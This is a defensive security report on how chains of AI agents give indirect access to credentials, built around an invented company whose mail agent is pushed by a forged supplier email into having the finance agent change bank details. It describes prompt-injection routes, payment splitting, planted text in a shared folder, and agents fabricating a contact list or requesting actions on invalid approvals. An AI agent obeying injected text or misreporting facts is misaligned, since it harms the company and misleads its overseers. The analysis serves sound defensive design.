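# Indirect access through chains of AI agents, and where to require human approval

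## Agents, credentials and the example used throughout

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, for instance by reading a mailbox or entering a payment. A company that runs several agents can give each one its own keys and passwords to keep the agent that reads outside email away from the accounts. But if the mail-reading agent is allowed to send requests to a second agent that holds the key to the accounts, it can change the accounts through that agent. An agent has *indirect access* to a system when it can act on the system through other agents without having permission of its own.

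This report uses the example of an invented company with a mail agent and a finance agent. The mail agent reads incoming invoices and answers suppliers, but has no credential for the accounts system. An email arrives under a supplier's name, with a new bank account number and a request to use it from now on. The mail agent passes the request to the finance agent, the finance agent enters the new number, and the next payment goes to whoever wrote the email. Nobody stole a password, and each agent used only the rights the company had given it.

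### From text to action

A language model on its own produces text. The rest of an agent is ordinary software, which *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, calls the harness. The harness runs a loop in which the model plans a step, the harness turns the plan into an action, and the outcome goes back to the model as new input. The loop lets an agent try a second route when the first fails, which makes the agent useful but also makes its next action hard to predict.

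The action is a *tool call*, a request by an agent that makes a system outside the model read, write, send or run something. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) include both low-risk reads and writes with serious consequences in their definition, because both need someone's permission. They also cite a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026.

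Those repositories follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside tools. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specifies the exchange. The agent's software first fetches a list of tools from a server. Each entry has a name, a description and a schema, which is a template for the inputs the tool accepts. The software adds the entries to the model's input along with the user's request. When the model's output names a tool and fills in the inputs, the software sends a message to the server. In the specification's example, the tool is a weather service and the input is "New York". The server runs the tool and returns a result, the software adds the result to the model's input, and the model produces its next step.

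None of this requires a person to take part. The specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model may find and use them on its own. A person "should" always be able to refuse a call, but in technical standards "should" marks a recommendation, and the protocol lets each developer decide how, or whether, to ask for approval.

### When the tool is another agent

A developer can put an agent behind a tool definition. The finance agent then appears in the mail agent's tool list with a name, a description and a schema, like the weather service. The entry need not reveal that a second language model handles the calls, or which credentials that second agent holds. If the schema accepts only an invoice number, the mail agent can only look up an invoice, but if it accepts free text, the mail agent can send the finance agent any request.

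The other route is a protocol made for the purpose. The best known is Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google published in April 2025 and which reached version 1.0 in March 2026. Ghumare (2026) explains its parts in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers. An agent publishes a card, a small file that describes what the agent can do, where to reach it and how callers can prove their identity to it. A calling agent sends a message, and the receiving agent usually opens a task, which has a number and a state such as "working" or "completed". The protocol treats the receiving agent as opaque, so the caller sees the card and the task's state but not the other agent's tools, memory or plan. A2A and MCP are often used together. For example, the finance agent could receive a task over A2A and then use MCP to reach the accounts system.

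Two agents can also affect each other without calling each other. Reid and colleagues count any channel that makes one agent's behaviour depend on another's as a link. One of their examples is a file system that both agents read and write.

On the best evidence, few organisations run agents that call other agents. In mid-2026 Reid and colleagues consulted people at online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent start-ups, and concluded that "multi-agent coordination by design is rare". Coding tools were the exception, because their lead agents already start worker agents and give each a part of the job. Some customer-service systems also pass a query from one agent to a specialist, usually in a single handover. The researchers had not yet seen an organisation deliberately connect agents from different business functions through an explicit protocol, so the invented company is somewhat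 ahead of common practice. But agents that work for different employees can already come into contact unplanned, through shared documents, calendars and code.

Conversations are weak evidence (Reid and colleagues thank ten people by name for them), and vendors report more activity. Databricks, which sells a data platform, reported that use of multi-agent systems grew by 327 per cent in four months, according to iStart's *AI agents are booming, deployments are not*. That trade-press article criticises the company for vague figures, usually bare percentages. Growth at that rate from a very small base would fit what Reid and colleagues heard. More than 150 organisations support A2A, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms*, though an organisation can support a standard for years before it runs anything important on it.

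### Credentials, tokens and scopes

A *credential* is a key, password or token that a system accepts as proof of a right to act. An agent can use a credential that its language model never sees, because the software around the model can store the credential and attach it to a request after the model has chosen the action.

The crudest kind of credential is the API key, a fixed string of characters that a program sends with every request. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by staff of the US standards institute, describes three problems with it. Anyone who obtains the key can use it, because it does not prove who is calling. It also tends to give access to the whole service, with no way to limit the caller to certain operations. Finally, people leave these keys unprotected in configuration files and logs.

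An *access token* can be much narrower. Under OAuth 2.0, the usual standard, the data's owner or an administrator approves a program's request for access, a server issues the program a token, and the program presents the token each time it calls the service. The token's *scopes* list what it permits. If its only scope is reading the ledger, any attempt to change the ledger with it fails, whatever text the model has produced. Some token formats can record more than others about who passed a task to whom.

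*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft for NIST by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), notes that MCP uses OAuth as its main way to authorise agents. An MCP server may list only the tools that the caller's scopes permit. A July draft at the IETF (2026), the body that publishes internet standards, also applies existing standards to agents and proposes no new protocol. But these standards were designed for a simpler situation. An article from O'Reilly points out that the OAuth pattern suits a person who clicks "Allow" and a single program that receives a token. It does not settle what should happen when that program hands part of the task to a second agent, and the second to a third.

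A request goes through two checks before it takes effect, and people often confuse them. *Authentication* establishes who is calling, and *authorisation* determines whether the caller may take this particular action. A system can authenticate a caller correctly and still authorise it wrongly because, as Surapani and colleagues observe, an agent may hold a valid token but lack the delegated authority for a specific request. Agents complicate these checks because four separate parties may be involved: the model that chose the action, the person who asked for the task, the software that holds the credential and the service that receives the request.

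When the bank account is changed, the accounts system correctly authenticates the finance agent. It then correctly finds that the agent's credential covers changes to bank details, but neither check identifies who wanted the change.

### The example company

The company has three agents. The mail agent reads the invoice mailbox, answers suppliers by email and may call the finance agent. The report agent is open to every employee and saves its work in a shared folder. The finance agent reads that folder and is the only agent with a credential for the accounts system, which lets it read the ledger, change suppliers' bank details and release payments of up to 10,000 euros each.

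The example also includes Ana, an employee whose only permission in the accounts system is to read the ledger, and Ben, the finance manager, who may approve changes and payments.

| Who | Rights in the accounts system | May call | Reads from | Writes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail agent | None | Finance agent | Invoice mailbox; the finance agent's replies | Suppliers, by email |
| Report agent | None | No other agent | Employees' requests | Shared folder |
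| Finance agent | Read the ledger; change suppliers' bank details; release payments of up to 10,000 euros each | No other agent | Shared folder; the mail agent's requests; the ledger | Accounts system; replies to the mail agent |
| Ana | Read the ledger | Report agent | The ledger | Requests to the report agent |
| Ben | Approve changes and payments | Report agent | Requests for approval | Decisions on changes and payments |
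| Suppliers | None | No agent | The mail agent's emails | Invoice mailbox |

Someone who audited only the second column would probably see no problem. The agent that handles mail from strangers has no rights over money, and neither does the agent that any employee can use. The mail agent is also linked to the finance agent for a legitimate reason. When a supplier asks whether the company has paid an invoice, the mail agent can get the answer only from the finance agent.

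Many real arrangements would be worse than the invented company's. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-authored with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a scenario in which an organisation gives one procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and gains all of the agent's access. The attacker can then alter contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because each action carries a trusted agent's identity. The guidance's remedies include using separate agents for separate functions, which the invented company does, and strictly controlling what passes between them.

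### One email, followed along the chain

A *principal* is a person, agent or service whose authority a company can state, limit and record. Ana, Ben, the three agents and the accounts system are all principals. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that developers build each agent as a distinct principal with its own cryptographic keys, because agents that share a key appear in the logs under the same identity.

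A *delegation chain* is the sequence of principals through which a task passes, from the person who started it to the system that acts. In the example of the supplier's email, the company set the mail agent to work on the mailbox, the mail agent calls the finance agent, and the finance agent calls the accounts system. The writer of the email supplied only the text and is not part of the chain, because nobody at the company delegated anything to that person.

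Text can be enough because of *prompt injection*, in which someone places text in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. The mail agent's model receives its own instructions and the supplier's email as one run of text. Developers can mark the email as data, or train a model to give such text less weight, but *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's cyber security agency, the NCSC, describes these measures as attempts to add a distinction to a technology that does not inherently make one. The agency prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". "Confused deputy" is an older computer security term for a program that uses its own rights for a requester who lacks them.

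The email crosses a *trust boundary* when it enters the mailbox. A trust boundary is a line in the system where software must check a request afresh, because the two sides do not deserve equal trust. Most companies would draw one between the internet and the mailbox. The invented company needs a second between the mail agent and the finance agent, because the mail agent's request can carry content from the email. If the finance agent accepts the request merely because a colleague's agent sent it, the second boundary gives no protection. The check must happen in an *enforcement point*, which is software that runs outside the model and allows, refuses or holds a tool call. A rule in the finance agent's instructions would not be enough, because it would depend on the same model that can be confused.

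Sometimes the check should hold an action at a *human checkpoint*, a point where the action waits for a named person's decision. Here, that person would be Ben. The Australian Signals Directorate advises that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

*Step-up authorisation* means requiring a fresh, stronger or more specific grant before an action proceeds. The finance agent might work all day with a token that only lets it read the ledger, and need a new one, limited to one supplier and one account number, before it changes any bank details. A2A has a task state for this pause, and the request for authorisation can travel back up the delegation chain until it reaches someone who can decide. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) notes that the A2A specification expressly leaves open what the resulting permission covers, how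 long it lasts and how it is revoked, so the company would have to settle these itself.

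## How the right to call an agent becomes access to what it holds

In the example company's table of rights, the mail agent's entry for the accounts system is "None". That is correct for the mail agent's own credentials, but it omits what the mail agent can cause through the finance agent. The computer security paper *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) distinguishes a program's *permissions*, the actions it may perform on things it can access directly, from its *authority*, all the effects it may cause either directly or through other programs it may interact with.

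### Permission and authority

In Miller and Shapiro's example, a user named Alice has permission to read /etc/passwd, the file in which Unix systems list user accounts, and another user, Bob, does not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, he has authority to read the file, although he still has no permission. His authority depends on Alice's permission to read the file, her permission to talk to him, and her behaviour in passing the text on. An administrator can look up both permissions in the system's settings, but no list of permissions records her behaviour.

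The finance agent corresponds to Alice and the mail agent to Bob. The finance agent holds the credential, the two agents are allowed to exchange messages, and the finance agent tends to follow the instructions in them.

A company's list of permissions can be misleading even when the company follows good practice. Miller and Shapiro discuss an earlier proposal to give security officers a list of everyone with access to a compromised file. The list would omit anyone who reaches the file through a go-between, and careful programmers build go-betweens specifically to grant restricted access. The old rule of "least privilege" is ambiguous for the same reason, since it could mean least permission or least authority. The mail agent has the least permission possible in the accounts system, but its authority there extends to payments.

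Miller and Shapiro adapted their distinction from *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System* by Bishop and Snyder (1979), which explains how users obtain information they have no right to read. The user acquires the right itself in a *de jure* transfer, whereas in a *de facto* transfer the user gets the information, usually as a copy and with somebody's help, and may never get the right.

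In Bishop and Snyder's example, the users are Abel, Baker and Charlie. Abel has the power to take Baker's rights and uses it to obtain Baker's right to read a file, which is a de jure transfer. Baker asks Charlie to copy a private file into a mailbox file that both of them can open, then reads the copy there, which is a de facto transfer. Abel can also combine the two kinds of transfer by taking Baker's right to read the mailbox and then reading a copy that Charlie may have meant for Baker alone. Bishop and Snyder do not treat a copy as equal to the right, because the copy may be incomplete or inaccurate and does not reflect later changes to the original.

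The invented company has only de facto transfers, so it would not find them by checking who holds tokens. That check would reveal a de jure transfer, such as the finance agent sending its access token to the mail agent.

### The confused deputy

The best-known confused deputy was a program at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy published the story in *The Confused Deputy* in 1988 and described it as nearly true, with inessential details changed.

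Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in SYSX, so Tymshare gave it permission to write files in that directory. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

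Hardy rejects the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse any file in another directory, but users had good reasons to name such files. It could refuse files in SYSX, but the directory did not yet have that name when the programmers wrote the code, and some users might have legitimate access to it. Blocking the billing file by name would not help much, because SYSX held other sensitive files and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code was correct until Tymshare added the licence. From then on the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the licence, and no way to specify which to use for a particular file.

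Tymshare added a command for choosing between the two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy's preferred remedy is a *capability*, a reference that identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. A user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, and a user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it. The mail agent's request is much closer to the file name, because it contains only a supplier and an account number, and the finance agent adds the authority.

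Hardy's point about the licence also applies to agents. An agent that was safe while only the finance department could call it may become unsafe when an administrator adds the mail agent to its callers, even if nobody changes the agent itself. Surapani and colleagues note that agents also differ from Hardy's case: an agent's choice of action is probabilistic and depends on its prompt, authority is spread over people, agents and services, and the improper request arrives inside a document or an email. In their version of the invoice attack, a user authorises an agent only to summarise invoices, but the agent passes work to a finance agent without passing on the read-only limit.

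Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, state the condition formally. Let R be a set of pairs, where the pair (a, b) means that a has permission to access or influence b. If one draws the permissions as a graph, each pair is an edge. An agent acts as a confused deputy when

(user, target) ∉ R, (agent, target) ∈ R, and the agent's action accesses the target.

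In one example, an employee asks an agent for everyone's salary. The employee doesn't have permission to use the personnel database, but the agent does, and it runs the query.

The condition fits the change of bank details if the mail agent takes the user's place. It also fits a request the company wants to allow, in which the mail agent asks whether an invoice has been paid. The mail agent has no edge to the ledger, but the finance agent has one and reads the ledger. The condition therefore covers both useful and harmful indirect access. To tell them apart, the company has to decide what the mail agent should be able to reach and record it as a permission, such as an edge from the mail agent to the payment status of an invoice. The accounts system may have no such permission, but software in front of the finance agent can create one.

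Siu and colleagues also reserve the term for requesters whose identity the system has verified. They would class the supplier's email as prompt injection, because nobody verified its writer. In the example, the injected text changes what the mail agent asks for, and that request then makes the finance agent a confused deputy.

### Three forms of indirect access

The simplest form of indirect access is causing an action. The mail agent asks the finance agent to change a bank account or release a payment, and the finance agent does so with its own credential. The mail agent needs nothing back, so a company that inspects only the replies would miss the action. The limits on the credential still apply, but they may be weaker than they look. The finance agent is allowed to release up to 10,000 euros per payment, so a request for 30,000 euros could go through as three payments unless other software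 adds them up.

The mail agent can also receive data in a reply. Suppose a supplier asks about one invoice and the finance agent answers with the supplier's whole payment history, or with another supplier's bank details. The accounts system is unchanged, but the mail agent now has a copy of information it has no permission to read, and it can email that copy outside the company. Bishop and Snyder call this route "pass", one of their four rules for de facto transfer, in which a program that can read from one place and write to another transfers information from the first to the second.

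An instruction to keep the reply short and relevant does not reliably prevent this. Reid and colleagues cite tests in which agents summarising meetings between several parties leaked private information in about 40 per cent of cases, despite explicit privacy instructions. A meeting summary is harder to check than an invoice status, so the figure does not apply directly to the finance agent. Replies that are harmless individually can also reveal protected information when combined. Surapani and colleagues compare this to an old database problem, in which someone works out a protected fact by combining permitted queries. If the mail agent asked about enough invoices, it could work out which suppliers the company pays late, though no single reply contained that information.

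In the least visible form, one agent changes something that another agent will read later, without calling that agent. In the example, this can happen through the shared folder. Ana could ask the report agent for a report on suppliers that includes the sentence "Supplier 114 has moved to the following bank account". If the finance agent reads the report next week and updates its records, Ana has changed the supplier's bank account on record with permission only to read the ledger. A list of who may call the finance agent would not include Ana or the report agent.

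Under Bishop and Snyder's "post" rule, one user writes to a shared file and another reads it. Their rules cover only the transfer of information. With ordinary software, that transfer often has no further effect, because a program that reads a report as data will not follow instructions in it. But a language model can treat the same text as an instruction or an established fact, and then act on it.

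This can happen without an attacker. Reid and colleagues describe an incident from mid-2025 in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. One agent, running OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people and asked another to look it up. The second agent created an empty file with the list's name. Other agents found the file and took its name as proof that the list existed. Four of them spent four days searching for the list while people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

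### Whose identity the second agent uses

The caller's access also depends on whose rights the second agent uses when it contacts the system behind it. Companies sometimes overlook this because they have already restricted who may call the agent. ServiceNow's *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio* (2026), the documentation for a business platform on which companies build agents, warns that the list of permitted callers has no effect on what the agent may do once it is running. A separate setting makes the agent run either as a "dynamic user", with the rights of the person who invoked it, or as an "AI user", with fixed rights of its own.

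If the company let Ana call the finance agent directly, what she could reach would depend heavily on the finance agent's identity, and so would what the mail agent could reach.

| Identity the finance agent uses | What Ana could do through it | What the mail agent could do through it | Who appears in the accounts system's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| The caller's | Read the ledger | Nothing | Ana or the mail agent |
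| Its own | Read the ledger; change bank details; release payments of up to 10,000 euros each | The same as Ana | The finance agent |
| Its builder's, if Ben built it | Approve changes and payments | The same as Ana | Ben |
| A shared account | Anything the account permits | The same as Ana | The shared account |
| The caller's and its own, combined | Read the ledger | Nothing | Both |

If the finance agent uses the caller's identity, the caller gains no new rights in the accounts system by calling it. According to ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents*, this is the default there, and an administrator can further limit the rights to those the agent needs. But the mail agent has no rights in the accounts system, so it could no longer find out whether an invoice had been paid. Using the caller's identity also gives little protection when the caller has broad rights.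 If Ben runs an agent that reads a report containing a planted instruction, the agent has Ben's rights when it reads that instruction.

In a longer chain, it may not be obvious who the caller is. When a ServiceNow workflow runs as an AI user and invokes an agent, the platform checks the AI user's roles against the agent's list of callers. It does not check the person who started the workflow, so a fixed identity early in a chain can hide that person from every later step.

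If the finance agent uses its own identity, as in the example, every caller gets the same access, whatever their own rights. That access is limited only by the agent's rights and the requests it accepts. Fixed identities persist partly for practical reasons. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* explains that agents in Slack, a workplace chat service, generally rely on connections set up in advance, because Slack cannot pause a run while a person signs in. The same problem arises when an agent works through a mailbox at night.

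When an agent runs under its builder's identity, its callers can do whatever that employee is allowed to do. Microsoft permits this by default in Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents. If Ben had connected the finance agent with his own login, a caller could get approval for changes that should wait for Ben, and the log would record Ben as the approver.

A shared account tends to collect the rights that all its users need, so each caller may have access to things that only another agent needs. It also makes the log much less useful. Reid and colleagues list shared accounts among the reasons a company may identify the agent at fault but be unable to connect it to a responsible person. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* describes a shared connection that builders can use so that people who run an agent do not have to sign in. It recommends using a service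 account for this connection, which belongs to software rather than an employee.

Shared accounts are common. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More than two thirds of organizations cannot clearly distinguish AI agent* reports a survey in which 43 per cent of organisations used shared service accounts for agents, 52 per cent used identities for applications or other software, and 31 per cent used the identities of human users. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) gives the same first two figures and adds that 36 per cent assigned agents their own identities. The percentages add up to far more than 100, so many organisations must use several arrangements at once, and an auditor who knows a company's official policy may still not know which identity a particular agent uses.

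The combined identity in the last row exists in practice. GitLab's *Composite identity* describes a token that identifies both the person who started a task and the agent's service account, and permits only what both may do. If the person has a senior role in a software project and the service account a junior one, the agent works with the junior role. This prevents Ana from gaining rights through the agent and still records that an agent did the work. However, the token does not confine the agent to the task, and the agent can reach every project open to both the person and the service account, including projects where that person has never used it.

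### Whether the finance agent's refusals count

Ben could reasonably object that the finance agent, unlike a 1970s compiler, has a language model that can detect signs of invoice fraud and refuse a suspicious request. Surapani and colleagues accept that some training methods demonstrably reduce how often models propose unauthorised actions, and they recommend such training as a first filter.

But developers generally do not train models to question the authority of whoever sends them a prompt, according to Reid and colleagues, so an agent tends to accept another agent's request as legitimate. The finance agent may also lack the information it would need to refuse. Suppliers do change banks, and if the mail agent writes only "Please update the account number for supplier 114", nothing in the request shows that it began with an email from a stranger. In a milder example from Reid and colleagues,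 a chatbot asks a booking agent for a contractor's flight but leaves out the departure airport and class of travel. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive at head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong city. A more careful model might ask about the missing details, but it could not recover them from the request alone.

How much weight to give the refusals depends on what the company wants to know. Miller and Shapiro describe two ways to calculate a *bound* on authority, which is an outer limit on what a program could bring about. An *arrangement-only* bound uses only the permissions and assumes that every program might do anything its permissions allow. A *partially behavioural* bound is tighter because it also accounts for how some of the programs behave. Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues later proposed formal definitions of permission, authority and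 several such bounds in *Permission and Authority Revisited* (2016).

For the mail agent, the arrangement-only bound includes all three of the finance agent's rights. For example, the mail agent can call the finance agent, which can release payments, so the mail agent may be able to release payments too. If the company counts on the finance agent to refuse everything except questions about invoices, the partially behavioural bound includes only reading the ledger. Ben's objection is in effect a proposal to use this second bound.

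Miller and Shapiro use behavioural bounds themselves, for programs such as the Caretaker. Suppose Alice wants to give Bob access to a third party, Carol, that she can later withdraw. She gives him the Caretaker, a program of a few lines that forwards his messages to Carol until Alice tells it to stop. Alice can read the code and see that no message from Bob will make it hand over direct access to Carol, so she has good reason to rely on its behaviour. For potential adversaries, Miller and Shapiro advise her to rely on the arrangement alone.

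The finance agent does not offer the same assurance, because its behaviour depends on what it reads. Siu and colleagues model an agent as drawing each action from a probability distribution that depends on the user's prompt, everything the agent has seen so far and its stored memory. That input includes a request from the mail agent or a report in the shared folder. If the company relied on the finance agent's refusals to limit what people can do, those same people could influence whether it refuses.

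Testing the agent helps less than one might expect. Suppose it wrongly accepts one forged request in a thousand, and that each attempt is independent. An attacker who sends 1,000 emails then has about a 63 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). A real attacker would also rewrite the email after each failure. But failed attempts can reveal an attack early, as David C points out in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He advises designers to ask what would happen in the worst case if an attacker had direct access to the agent's tools, which amounts to the arrangement-only bound.

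That bound produces false alarms. It can reliably show that something is impossible, but if it doesn't rule something out, that thing may or may not be possible. In the invented company, suppliers reach the finance agent through the mailbox and the mail agent, while Ana and Ben reach it through the report agent and the shared folder. If any text might steer any agent, then suppliers, Ana, Ben, the mail agent and the report agent might each be able to use all three of the finance agent's rights. That makes fifteen warnings for one small company, with no indication of which to deal with first. The bound also ignores safeguards that work. For the Caretaker, it would include the possibility that the program gives Bob direct access to Carol, which Alice built it to prevent. Miller and Shapiro blame this kind of reasoning for published claims that certain systems could not withdraw access, although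 Redell had described the Caretaker in 1974.

The company can remove some false alarms by implementing the behaviour it counts on in ordinary code instead of relying on the model. For example, the mail agent could be allowed to submit only an invoice number, which a short program looks up, returning "paid" or "unpaid" without involving the model. The mail agent's authority through that route is then limited to learning whether invoices are paid, and an auditor can confirm this by reading the program. The program doesn't change access to the shared folder, so Ana's route to the bank details would still be classified as "maybe".

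## Drawing the paths: what the diagram must show

The example company's table of rights contains every fact about the supplier's route to the bank details, but a reader has to piece the route together from the rows for the suppliers, the mail agent and the finance agent. This takes a minute with three agents, but once there are a few hundred, nobody will manage it from a table, and the company needs a diagram that shows the whole route.

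Such a diagram shows which steps are possible, but not the order in which agents will take them. *Bounded Agents* (2026), a paper on delegation between agents, explains that nobody can draw that order in advance because it forms while the model runs and depends on context that includes untrusted documents and other agents' messages.

### Nodes

The nodes are people, outsiders, agents, credentials, data stores and rights. Outsiders such as suppliers have their own category because the company has not verified who they are. Each credential also stands for the account it opens. A data store is anything that one party can write to and another can read later, so the invoice mailbox and the shared folder both count.

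Each right on a system needs its own node. If the accounts system were a single node, Ana's line to it would look the same as Ben's, although Ana can only read the ledger and Ben can approve payments. The finance agent's three rights need three nodes for the same reason.

Names make poor identifiers once a company stores the diagram as data. *Attack Graph Model Design Requirements and Examples* (Robbins, 2025) sets out rules for BloodHound, a tool that maps the routes an attacker could take through a company's accounts and computers. One rule requires every node to have a unique and permanent identifier, which usernames and email addresses do not provide. A live finance agent and its test copy are separate nodes, even if both appear on screen as "Finance agent".

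### Edges, and which way influence runs

Robbins also requires every arrow to point in the direction of access or attack. When a user belongs to a group, the arrow points from the user to the group, because members gain the group's privileges. An arrow from the group to the user would not show a route, because the group gains no control over its members.

Under this rule, the arrow for "reads from" points in the opposite direction from what the wording suggests. When the mail agent reads from the mailbox, the arrow goes from the mailbox to the mail agent, because the mailbox influences the agent.

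| Edge | Influence runs from | Influence runs to | Evidence for drawing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| may call | The caller | The called agent | The agent's sharing setting or list of permitted callers |
| acts as | The agent | The account whose rights it uses | The authentication setting of each tool; the identity in an access token; the target system's log |
| holds credential | The agent | The credential | The agent's stored connections; any secrets in its configuration |
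| may write | The writer | The data store | The store's access list; for a mailbox, whether it accepts outside mail |
| reads from | The data store | The reader | The agent's list of tools and data sources; the store's access log |
| may edit the instructions of | The editor | The agent | The agent's list of owners and co-authors |
| returns output to | The called agent | The caller | The tool's output definition; recorded replies |

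A plain line labelled "has right" connects a person or account to each right they have in the system itself. The finance agent needs an "acts as" line because it uses its own account, but an agent that uses its caller's identity does not.

The "may edit the instructions of" edge is the easiest to forget, and the company's table of rights has no column for it. Someone who can rewrite the finance agent's instructions doesn't need to trick it with a forged email. A tool's supplier has a weaker form of the same power. Surapani and colleagues list as a threat a tool provider who misrepresents a tool through its name, description or schema.

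*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) uses a sparser notation with three forms: a user sends a query to an agent, an agent invokes a tool with certain inputs, or one agent sends another a message. These forms can describe what happened in a run, but a tool call includes only the agent, the tool and the inputs, so an auditor would still have to find out whose account the agent used.

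### What counts as evidence

A setting shows what is possible, a token shows what one request carried, and a log shows only what has happened. An empty log is therefore a poor reason to leave an edge out of the diagram. Microsoft (2026) warns that people can still call a published agent that nobody has used for weeks.

The same post describes ten common misconfigurations in Copilot Studio, each with at least one ready-made search query. Several of the queries find edges directly, including those for agents shared with the whole organisation ("may call"), agents that use their builder's credentials ("acts as"), secrets written into an agent's configuration ("holds credential") and agents that send email to outside addresses ("returns output to"). In the opening example, a single agent has more than half of the ten risks. A support employee builds it for the help desk, connects it to a company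 database and switches off authentication because only colleagues will use it.

An auditor has to read the credential setting for each tool rather than rely on documentation about defaults. According to Microsoft's post, tools in Copilot Studio use the end user's credentials by default, but certain tools default to the builder's.

A diagram can omit permissions even when the data behind it was read correctly. In Entra, Microsoft's identity service, an agent can inherit permissions from a template called a blueprint. Semperis, a company that sells security software for such directories, found that the beta version of Microsoft's programming interface lists these inherited permissions but the standard version does not, so an audit script that uses the standard version would miss them. Checking the agent's token can help, because it contains the merged permissions, with those the agent uses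 on behalf of a person in one field and those it uses in its own right in another.

The diagram should include some edges that a search for routes should not follow. Robbins calls these edges *non-traversable* and compares them to closed roads on a map. In one example, an employee named Bob has an administrator role in Entra. Bob can take over an application only if he has a certain kind of role and it covers the right part of the directory, so Robbins draws the role and its scope as non-traversable edges. A program then looks for the dangerous combination and, if it finds one, adds a single traversable edge from Bob to the application.

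The invented company could use the same method for calls between agents. If it put the short invoice-status program between the mail agent and the finance agent, the diagram would still show the "may call" edge, marked as closed. It would also show a new open edge from the mail agent to the right to learn whether an invoice has been paid.

### Why one graph is not enough

Suppose the mail agent sends the finance agent two requests. One is a routine invoice query, which the company set up the mail agent to make. The other repeats a sentence from a stranger's email and asks for a new bank account number. Both requests follow the same "may call" edge in the diagram, and the finance agent uses the same account to carry them out.

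To separate such cases, Surapani and colleagues keep two graphs. The *delegation graph* records who holds authority and who passed it to whom. The *provenance graph* records where content came from and where it can flow. For the change of bank details, every step in the delegation graph is legitimate, but the provenance graph starts with the supplier. At each tool call, software should check the delegation graph to find out what authority is available, and the provenance graph to decide whether a request based on that content should be allowed to use it.

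The two graphs also follow different rules. In a well-built delegation graph, authority can only shrink as it passes down the chain, even if the chain branches and merges. Text flow has no such limit, so a sentence from someone with no rights can reach an agent that releases payments.

"Acts as" and "holds credential" belong to the delegation graph, while "may write", "reads from" and "returns output to" belong to the provenance graph. "May call" and "may edit the instructions of" belong to both. A call, for example, hands over a task and also carries text. Some nodes also appear in both graphs. The mailbox is in the delegation graph because the mail agent has a right to read it, and in the provenance graph because strangers write to it. Surapani and colleagues trace prompt injection to this overlap.

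*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three structures: who can deliver a message, whose signatures authorise an action, and who can request the action from a tool. In its example, an agent passes on a signed approval for a 100-dollar expense claim. The agent can deliver the approval without having the right to sign one, and payment still requires an agent to request it and the payment tool to accept the signatures. The paper marks each edge into an action as guarded if the tool checks the proof of authorisation before acting, and unguarded if it doesn't.

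That mark is worth adopting because, without it, a tool that checks approvals would look the same on the diagram as one that obeys every request. When Zhu and colleagues supplied invalid approvals, two language models, Nemotron and Llama, still requested the protected action in 52 and 54 per cent of trials. The tool carried out none of these requests, because it is designed to reject every invalid proof. Guarding an edge does not make it safe, however. In a separate test, a false claim passed the check because a compromised signer had validly signed it.

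### The example company, edge by edge

In the table below, influence runs from left to right, so the reader in a "reads from" row is on the right. A change of identity means that the next system receives the request under a name other than the originator's.

| From | Edge | To | Trust boundary | Change of identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | may write | Invoice mailbox | Internet to company | |
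| Invoice mailbox | reads from | Mail agent | | |
| Mail agent | may call | Finance agent | Mail to finance | Supplier to mail agent |
| Finance agent | returns output to | Mail agent | Finance to mail | |
| Mail agent | returns output to | Suppliers | Company to internet | |
| Ana, Ben | may call | Report agent | | |
| Report agent | may write | Shared folder | | Ana or Ben to report agent, if it saves under its own name |
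| Shared folder | reads from | Finance agent | Staff to finance | |
| Ledger | reads from | Finance agent | | |
| Finance agent | holds credential | Finance credential | | |
| Finance agent | acts as | Finance agent's account | | Mail agent or report agent to finance agent |
| Finance agent's account | has right | Read the ledger | | |
| Finance agent's account | has right | Change suppliers' bank details | | |
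| Finance agent's account | has right | Release payments of up to 10,000 euros each | | |
| Ana | has right | Read the ledger | | |
| Ben | has right | Approve changes and payments | | |

The table omits the requests that reach Ben for approval, because their place depends on where the company decides to put its approvals.

The apparent sender of the supplier's request changes twice on the way to the bank details. The finance agent receives the request from the mail agent, and the accounts system receives it from the finance agent. Ana's sentence about Supplier 114 takes the other route, but it also reaches the accounts system under the finance agent's name.

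The diagram needs a trust boundary at the shared folder because any employee can cause the report agent to write there, but very few employees are allowed to change a bank account. The company could easily miss this boundary. Everything in the folder comes from inside the company, so a diagram that separates only the internet from the internal network would have no line there.

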